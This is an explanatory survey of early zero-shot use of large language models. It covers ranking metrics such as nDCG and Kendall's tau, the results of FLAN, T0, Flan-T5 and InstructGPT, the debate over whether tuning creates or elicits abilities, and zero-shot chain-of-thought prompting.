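# Zero-shot ranking and reasoning in large language models: what the early studies showed and where they struggled

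## Zero-shot use of language models and how rankings are scored

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Zero-shot use of such a model means describing a task to it in ordinary words, with no worked examples and no training on that task, and taking the text it produces as the answer. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups found that models used this way could work through arithmetic word problems and rank documents, films and products by relevance. They also recorded failures. For example, a model could rank the same films differently if the researchers listed them in a different order.

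### Prediction, prompts and examples

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. For a text $x$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, use the standard factorisation

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. To generate text, a program runs the model on the text so far, picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats.

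The prompt is the text the language model starts from. A system trained for one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. Since a sentence can describe a task, the prompt can include both the task and the input.

A ranking is one more text to generate. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, write the probability of a ranked list $R = (r_1, \dots, r_K)$ as

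$$P(R \mid \text{INST}, I, C) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(r_k \mid \text{INST}, I, C, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}),$$

where INST is the instruction, $I$ the items a user has already chosen and $C$ the candidates, the short list to put in order. The model writes its top item, then a second item given the first, and so on down. The candidates enter the prompt as text, so they have to stand in some order, and nothing in the formula forces the model to return the same ranking when that order changes.

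Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, established the terms for different ways of applying a model to a task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Few-shot use leaves the parameters unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt before the new case. Brown and colleagues used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens their model could read at once. One-shot use allows a single example, and zero-shot use allows only an instruction.

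### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-2 to test how well a model trained only to predict text could perform tasks without task-specific training. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web documents. They reasoned that web text contains many incidental examples of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation in brackets, and that a model would have to learn the tasks to predict such passages well enough.

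The results were suggestive but mostly poor. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples, though people score about 89. To get summaries of news articles, the team added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article. The summaries averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Without the "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.0, so the hint did work as an instruction, even though the summaries scored barely higher than random sentences. On factual questions from the Natural Questions set, GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

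Some of this work was not zero-shot in the later sense, because the prompts for translation and factual questions included example pairs to show the model what form of answer to give. Brown and colleagues, also at OpenAI, therefore called the older use of the term "potentially ambiguous" and began to state how many examples a prompt contained.

They tested their own model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on the same questions with zero, one and many examples. The table gives the percentage of factual questions it answered correctly without looking anything up. The last column shows results for T5, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for question answering.

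| Question set | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |

Zero-shot GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned model on TriviaQA. On WebQuestions, the examples nearly tripled its score. Ten to a hundred examples cannot teach a model many facts, so much of the knowledge behind the higher score must already have been in its parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

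LAMBADA, another of their tests, illustrates the point about form more clearly. It asks for the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must also be the last, so a model that merely continues text gives some probability to words that would carry the sentence on. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several. The score perhaps fell with one example because a single instance is too few to establish the pattern. Examples did not always help, and on the Winograd pronoun puzzles the three settings scored within two points of each other. On some artificial tasks, though, the model seems to have learned something new from the examples. When asked to remove punctuation inserted between the letters of a word, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with many.

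Few-shot prompting became the norm because of such figures. Brown and colleagues also observed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew, so there was little reason to expect that scale alone would make examples unnecessary. They acknowledged that the zero-shot setting was sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what format an instruction calls for. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, similarly suggested that a prompt without examples may look too little like the text the model learned from. They addressed this with instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Few-shot prompting was so standard that the first paper on prompting models to write out their reasoning did not report zero-shot scores, as Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) pointed out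 in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

### Fetching candidates, then reranking them

Search engines and recommender systems usually work in two stages. The first uses a system that needs little computation to select a short list of candidates from the whole collection. The second uses a more computationally demanding system to rerank the candidates, putting the most relevant first, but it cannot recover anything the first stage missed.

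The usual low-compute system for text search is BM25, a scoring formula that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It ignores word order and scores a document by the query words it contains. A word adds more to the score if it is rare in the collection and if the document repeats it. BM25 needs no labelled examples, and it is fast because it runs on an inverted index, a table that lists the documents containing each word. However, as *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) notes, every candidate must share at least one term with the query, so a search for "heart attack" will not find a page that uses only the term "myocardial infarction".

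The costlier system was, before large language models, typically a supervised ranker: a model that learns from queries and documents which people have labelled as relevant or not. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes the simplest recipe. A classifier estimates the probability that a text is relevant, and the system sorts the texts by that estimate. In monoBERT, the ranker from the 2019 paper, the classifier is BERT, a pretrained language model that reads the query and one candidate together, up to 512 tokens, and returns a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

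$$L = -\sum_{j \in \text{relevant}} \log s_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{not relevant}} \log (1 - s_j),$$

which is small when relevant candidates score near 1 and the others near 0. The model has to run once for every candidate. A hundred runs per query are affordable, and a run for every page in a large collection is not.

Large language models were limited to the second stage for the same reason. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give cost as their reason for testing the models only as rankers, on 20 candidates at a time. Their film dataset holds 3,706 titles averaging 17 tokens each, so listing them all would take about 63,000 tokens for every user, and listing those in their video-game dataset would take about 730,000. The texts in document search are longer. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT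 and GPT-4 as rerankers, started from the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest, which were still too many for ChatGPT to handle in one prompt.

### Scoring a ranking

Most of the ranking studies report normalised discounted cumulative gain at $k$, or nDCG@$k$. It rewards a system for placing relevant items near the top of its first $k$ places. Each item has a relevance grade $rel_i$, where $i$ is the place the system gave it. In the form that *RankSHAP* (2024), a paper on explaining rankings, credits to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), the grades count for less the further down they stand:

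$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}.$$

IDCG@$k$ is the DCG of the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking has an nDCG of 1. If a system returns three documents with grades 2, 0 and 1, in that order, its DCG is $2/1 + 0 + 1/2 = 2.5$. The ideal order is 2, 1, 0, with a DCG of $2 + 1/1.585 = 2.63$, so the nDCG is 0.95. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect nDCG because it cancels in the division, as *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes.

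Recommender studies often have just one relevant item per user, the one the user actually chose next. The ideal DCG is then 1, and the formula shrinks, as in the recommender paper *SISA-Rec* (2026), to

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \ \text{ if } r \le k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $r$ is the place of that item. At rank 1 the score is $1/\log_2 2 = 1$. At rank 2 it is $1/\log_2 3$, about 0.63, and at rank 3 it is $1/\log_2 4$, exactly 0.5. By rank 10 it has sunk only to 0.29. Most of the penalty falls on the first few places, and nDCG@1 is simply the share of users for whom the system put the right item on top.

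Papers commonly multiply nDCG scores by 100, and the results should be compared with a random baseline. For 20 candidates and one relevant item, a random shuffle averages 5 on nDCG@1, about 23 on nDCG@10 and about 35 on nDCG@20. In the film experiment of Hou and colleagues, BM25 scored 4.7, 17.9 and 33.2. Matching words between film titles was therefore no better than shuffling, although an nDCG@20 of 33 may look respectable on its own. The relevance labels are also crude, because a film the user would have loved but did not happen to watch next counts as irrelevant.

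BM25 has more text to match in document search. On the 43 queries of the TREC 2019 deep learning track, a standard web-search test, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports an nDCG@10 of 50.6 for BM25 and 70.5 after monoBERT, a supervised ranker, reranked its top 100 results. On Touché, a test of finding arguments for debates, the same reranking lowered the score from 44.2 to 31.8. Supervised rankers could make rankings much worse on material unlike their training data, which is part of why a ranker that needed no such training was attractive.

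Since nDCG compares a ranking with the right answers, it cannot directly show whether a model gives the same ranking twice. For that, Bito and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings of the same $n$ items pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, and $n_d$ is the number in opposite orders. For the lists A, B, C and A, C, B, two of the three pairs (A–B and A–C) agree and one (B–C) does not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Comparing A, B, C with its reverse, C, B, A, gives −1 because all three pairs disagree, while identical lists give 1. The share of pairs in agreement is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings disagree on a quarter of their pairs.

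Tau gives every pair of items the same weight. If a model ranks three items in the order A, B, C and only A is relevant, swapping B and C leaves nDCG at 1, while swapping A and B lowers it to 0.63. Tau between the original and swapped rankings is 0.33 in both cases. A model's rankings may therefore be unstable as measured by tau even though its nDCG drops little.

### Three senses of "zero-shot"

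In its plainest sense, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. Anyone who has the prompt can check this, though some cases are borderline. For example, one of the prompts that Hou and colleagues class as zero-shot includes a demonstration made from the user's own history, which shows the model which film to recommend after the ones the user had watched.

A second meaning is that nobody has trained the model on the task. How much this rules out depends on what counts as the same task. Hou and colleagues called a method zero-shot if it had not been trained on the target dataset, even if it had been pretrained on other data. Wei and colleagues were stricter and treated a dataset as unseen only if their instruction tuning had included no dataset of the same type. A recommender trained on book purchases and tested on video games would be zero-shot under the first rule but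 not the second. Both rules allow what a model learns from ordinary text, such as the stray translations in the web pages used to train GPT-2.

The third meaning is that the model's training data did not include the test data. This is much harder to establish. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test sets from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Researchers who used ChatGPT or GPT-4 through a paid interface could not search for overlaps, because OpenAI had not published the training data. The studies from 2021 to 2023 therefore mostly established that their prompts contained no examples and that the researchers had not trained the model on the task themselves. Few could show that the questions or answers were absent from its training data.

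## Instruction tuning and zero-shot performance on unseen tasks

Instruction tuning was an attempt to close the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, so that users would not need to find examples for every new task. The best-known early test is FLAN (Finetuned Language Net), which Wei and colleagues built at Google in 2021.

### Building and testing FLAN

Wei and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a model with 137 billion parameters that Google had pretrained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. They gathered 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (determining whether one sentence follows from another).

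For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. When the answer had to come from a fixed set, the prompt also listed the options. Without the list, a model might split its probability among many ways of saying "yes", making "no" look more likely.

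Training then mixed all the datasets, using a randomly chosen template for each example and at most 30,000 examples per dataset. It took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning chips and used less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

To test FLAN on natural language inference, the team tuned a copy of LaMDA-PT on the other task clusters, without any inference datasets. To test it on translation, they tuned a separate copy without the translation datasets. "FLAN" therefore refers to several models, and the scores in the paper don't all come from the same one.

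Some earlier work had held out only the test dataset, which is a weaker test because datasets in the same cluster are very similar. For instance, SNLI and RTE are both inference datasets. A model tuned on SNLI has already been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, so RTE mostly tests whether that skill carries over to new sentences. If the training data include no inference datasets, the model has to identify the task from the instruction. Wei and colleagues also removed some related clusters. When testing inference, they left out paraphrase detection, because asking whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to asking whether each implies the other.

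Later results suggest that this precaution was worthwhile. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 13B on 37 of FLAN's datasets. The model's margin over random guessing was largest on datasets it had trained on, smaller on related ones and smallest on tasks outside all the clusters. They saw the same trend when they systematically varied the tuning tasks and tested on two inference datasets, but it was not statistically significant. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the boundaries between clusters are partly a matter of judgement.

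### FLAN's results

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Both counts use the template that did best on development data, a set of labelled examples kept apart for making such choices. Someone with no labelled examples could not choose a template this way, so Wei and colleagues also reported the average over all templates. On ANLI R2, an inference dataset, the best template scored 44.0 and the average was 43.9. On CommitmentBank, an inference dataset with only 56 validation examples, the best template scored 83.9 and the average was 64.1, both above GPT-3's 46.4.

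GPT-3 also had different training data, so a comparison with it cannot isolate the effect of tuning. LaMDA-PT is the better baseline. The table shows LaMDA-PT's scores with and without examples in the prompt, next to FLAN's scores without examples, averaged over templates. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

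| Task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Choosing a story's ending (Story Cloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| Natural language inference (ANLI R1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

Instruction tuning raised the model's zero-shot performance on sentiment, trivia and translation to almost exactly the level already reached with a few examples. It raised performance on story endings and inference well above that level.

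Instruction tuning did not help on every task. On seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. After tuning, the average score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and from 68.3 to 67.3 on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Wei and colleagues explained that such tasks amount to finishing a sentence, which the model already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because tuning raised the score on Story Cloze, another completion task among the seven, by almost 13 points.

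### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues then varied the instruction-tuning data while holding out three clusters of tasks: inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model has no document to consult. They added the other seven clusters one at a time. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at the seventh. Using more datasets within each cluster also helped, by almost 10% on average. Writing more templates for the same dataset made hardly any difference.

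They also tested whether the instructions mattered, since practice on many tasks might have been enough. FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out task clusters. A model tuned on inputs and outputs without instructions averaged 37.3, and its score on closed-book questions was less than half of FLAN's. That model saw instructions for the first time during the test, which may have lowered its score. Another model was both trained and tested on inputs that began with the name of the task and dataset, but it still averaged only 47.0.

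The most surprising result was that tuning helped only the larger models. Wei and colleagues found that models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters improved on tasks held out of training, while those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion got worse. They suggested that the roughly 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general.

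### T0 and the small-model reversal

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) soon found the opposite in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's size. They also used 62 datasets in 12 types of task, but they held out four types at once (inference, coreference, sentence completion and choosing between senses of a word), so they could test a single model on all four. The team encouraged the 36 people who contributed prompts to be inventive. One wrote as a website administrator who wants to know whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged.

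T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. T0's score on each dataset is the median over all prompts. Sanh and colleagues refused to select prompts on validation data, because doing so uses labelled examples of a task that is supposed to be unseen. They also tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, where guessing scores 50%. The prompt printed in the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the median of the other nine was 53.0%. GPT-3's published scores therefore probably reflect carefully chosen prompts. If so, T0's 9 out of 11 is a more conservative count than FLAN's 20 wins out of 25, because T0's results with typical prompts were compared with GPT-3's results with good ones, while FLAN also used good prompts.

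T0 did better than FLAN on RTE and CommitmentBank, about the same on Story Cloze, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, matched FLAN on ANLI and Winogrande. However, of the four task types held out from T0's training, T0++'s training excluded only natural language inference, so its Winogrande score did not measure performance on an unseen type of task.

T0's results also helped test the explanation for FLAN's failures at sentence completion. Its median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's, when the instructions were removed from the prompt. The instructions were evidently hurting performance on HellaSwag, but removing them made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

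Even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 improved with tuning, whereas FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model had done worse after it. Sanh and colleagues pointed to two differences, the underlying model and the variety of the prompts. FLAN was built on LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only model, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. T0 started from T5, which has one component that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer, and was first trained to fill in gaps in text. As for prompts, Wei and colleagues had found that extra templates made little difference to FLAN, but going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 improved T0's median score on 8 of the 11 datasets. Sanh and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

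### The larger Flan collection and Flan-T5

In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google scaled up the approach. Their collection, Flan 2022, combined the data behind FLAN and T0 with other sources, totaling 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. They used it to tune the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and a range of T5 models, producing Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, examined which parts of instruction tuning mattered. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different collections. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 41.4% zero-shot after tuning on FLAN's original data, 46.1% on an enlarged version of T0's, and 50.3% on the newer Flan 2022. The last score is slightly above that of OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model 58 times larger. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, however, the original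 FLAN data gave a slightly better zero-shot score than Flan 2022, 28.1 against 26.2.

These results also bear on the small-model reversal. A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on FLAN's data scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. It shows no sign of the damage that Wei and colleagues saw in their small models. This makes it less likely that the data caused the damage and more likely that the underlying models or the way the team trained them did. Longpre and colleagues also tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 tasks and the full collection. MMLU performance rose steadily with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full collection. The threshold of 8 billion parameters seems to have been specific to the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

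Longpre and colleagues also found that training on zero-shot and few-shot prompts together improved performance in both settings, although they had expected a trade-off. Making only 5% of the training prompts few-shot could markedly improve zero-shot scores. Reversing tasks, which FLAN had done on a small scale, mattered even more. Without it, the zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. The collection also included examples of written-out reasoning, which other researchers were by then eliciting without any training by asking a model to think step by step.

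However, Flan 2022 dropped the strict hold-out rule. MMLU was not in the training mixture, but many other question-answering datasets were. A high MMLU score therefore shows that the model can answer new questions in a familiar format, but not that it can do an unfamiliar type of task, which FLAN's cluster tests measured. Google released the weights of Flan-T5 but not Flan-PaLM, and researchers later used the Flan-T5 models to rank documents.

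### InstructGPT and human preferences

FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets with known answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started instead from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. Their model, InstructGPT, is a version of GPT-3 trained in three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of a further set of prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. It assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and its training minimises

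$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred in a pair, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses earned high scores from the reward model. For each response, the quantity to maximise is

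$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, which makes it harder to earn high scores with odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, and InstructGPT won 78% and 79% of the comparisons with those versions. They attributed this to the difference between academic datasets and real use. Classification and question answering made up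 about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The result reflects which responses contractors preferred, on prompts from the same source as the training prompts but from different customers. It does not show that InstructGPT was better at the tasks FLAN was built for. On some academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, training on preferences made the model worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last step of training. They did not hold out whole types of task. They observed that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and sometimes in languages other than English, both very rare in its tuning data, but they assessed this by looking at samples.

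### Does tuning teach new skills?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, described the training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI argued that the training had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Many researchers have since adopted this interpretation. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues, who had turned a pretrained model into a good instruction follower with only 1,000 examples, named a stronger version the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use.

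FLAN's scores partly support the view that instruction tuning draws out abilities a model already has. On sentiment, trivia and translation, five or ten examples brought the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, to the same level as tuning did, so the ability must already have been there. The natural language inference scores are harder to explain that way, because examples did not improve LaMDA-PT's score on ANLI R1, while tuning on other types of task added 8 points. Tuning may have taught the model something, or it may just draw out a latent ability better than examples do. The second explanation is somewhat more plausible because Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT prompts written for GPT-3 without adapting them, so its few-shot scores may understate what it could do.

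Comparisons of models' predictions before and after tuning also support the hypothesis. According to the literature review in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), researchers found that most of the changes affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and that the factual content came from the untuned model.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families and systematically compared their zero-shot performance with that of the untuned models given examples. The two were significantly correlated across tasks. On the tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests outside the tuning data, the tuned models solved only tasks that the untuned models could also solve with examples. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning does not create fundamentally new abilities and that pretraining data limit both kinds of model.

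The correlation supports that conclusion less strongly than the BIG-bench result does, since some tasks are harder than others for any model. The BIG-bench result is limited to six tasks and to models with at most 13 billion parameters. The study also used FLAN-style tuning, so it does not show what longer training or reinforcement learning might add.

Critics of the hypothesis that tuning only switches on existing abilities point out that more tuning data keep improving results. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how language models change during training, cites work from 2024 in which performance kept growing with the number of fine-tuning examples, much as it does in pretraining. If the hypothesis were true, one might expect the gains to level off quickly. *EvoLM* also cites researchers who doubt whether reinforcement learning adds any reasoning patterns that the pretrained model lacked.

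Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring it by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

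This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, training data or parameter changes. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one.

Nobody can compute the exact minimum program length, but any working program gives an upper limit. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of what the model needed must have been in its parameters already. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

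This definition also answers the objection about growing gains, because a task that takes little to do fairly well can take a lot to do very well. But it makes the hypothesis easier to defend. The claim is now only that many tasks are like this, so a task on which tuning does teach something new would not refute it. The experiments also don't rule out such teaching. Full post-training, the tuning developers do before release, raised the best GSM8K score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Since that training had included GSM8K's own training problems, some of the gain may have come from practice on the test's format and content.

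*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method does not determine whether post-training creates a new capability or draws out an existing one, so this has to be assessed separately for each model and skill. Imitating demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, if the demonstrations are good enough. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent if a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

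A more direct approach is to look inside the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal activations, and checked whether the models' own answers agreed with the probes. One test asked whether statements, some of them negated, were true. The probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several pretrained models did not reflect this. Post-training largely fixed the answers, which is close to what the elicitation view predicts. However, in the four models Laubrock traced in detail, the change was not confined to the last step of producing an answer. Changes in how the model represented the statement also contributed, strongly in one of them.

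Post-training could also make answers worse. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, their answers did not separate the two kinds well, although probes did, and post-training lowered their accuracy further on average. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of one experiment. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to mistake human messages for AI ones and vice versa.

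## Prompting a model to reason step by step without examples

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, improved a model's zero-shot answers by adding one sentence to the prompt, whereas instruction tuning improves them by changing the model's parameters. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the end of arithmetic problems, a version of InstructGPT wrote out its working and, on one set of problems, gave the right answer more than four times as often. They called the technique zero-shot chain of thought, where "chain of thought" means the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

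### Chain of thought with examples

The technique simplified one published a few months earlier in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each sample question with its answer. Wei and colleagues added the working between the two. In one of their examples, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three. The sample answer states that the cans hold six balls, adds 5 + 6 = 11, and then gives 11 as the answer. A model prompted with eight such examples tends to answer the next question in the same way.

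Eight handwritten examples raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on the GSM8K primary-school maths problems from 17.9% to about 57%. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems, with a second model trained to check its answers.

Writing out the steps changes what the model has to predict. When a model answers a question $x$ directly, it draws its answer $a$ from $P(a \mid x)$. If it first writes reasoning $z$, it draws the answer from $P(a \mid x, z)$, and the intermediate results are already in the text it is continuing.

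Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for why written reasoning helps, using LaMDA and PaLM. The extra text might help only by giving the model more computation, so they had the models write a row of dots before answering. This did about as well as no reasoning. The examples might only activate relevant knowledge, so they moved the reasoning to after the answer, and the benefit again disappeared. Writing just an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, where the questions are hard to turn into an equation without first working through them in words.

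### The two prompts

Zero-shot chain of thought needs no examples, but it runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question $x$ and, where the answer should begin, the phrase $t$, "Let's think step by step". The model continues from there and produces the reasoning $z$. The second prompt contains all the text so far plus an extraction phrase $e$, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes that sentence with $\hat{y}$:

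$$x\,t \;\longrightarrow\; z, \qquad\qquad x\,t\,z\,e \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{y}.$$

Both steps use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A short script then takes the first item in $\hat{y}$ that has the right form, which may be a number, a capital letter, or "yes" or "no". If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the script records 375. Few-shot prompts don't need the second step, because every example ends with "The answer is" and the model copies the format.

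In one problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. The model had to work out how long the candy would last. When prompted for the number immediately, it answered three days. After the first prompt of the new method, it wrote that Megan has 16 pieces, which makes 8 for the first day and 8 for the second. The program then fed the question and this reasoning back to the model, followed by the extraction phrase, and the model completed the sentence with 2, the correct answer.

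### Results on twelve datasets

Kojima and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets and 17 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. Six datasets contain arithmetic problems and two contain commonsense questions. Two more test symbolic reasoning. In one, the model has to join the last letters of four names, and in the other it has to determine whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. The last two involve working out a date and tracking objects that people have swapped.

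The table shows the percentage of correct answers from text-davinci-002, the version of InstructGPT used for most of the experiments. Each method has two scores because the team tried two phrases for extracting the answer. One specified the form of the answer, for example "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was "The answer is". When the model was prompted to reason first, both phrases began with "Therefore".

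| Dataset | Direct, form specified | Direct, plain phrase | Reasoning, form specified | Reasoning, plain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 22.4 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
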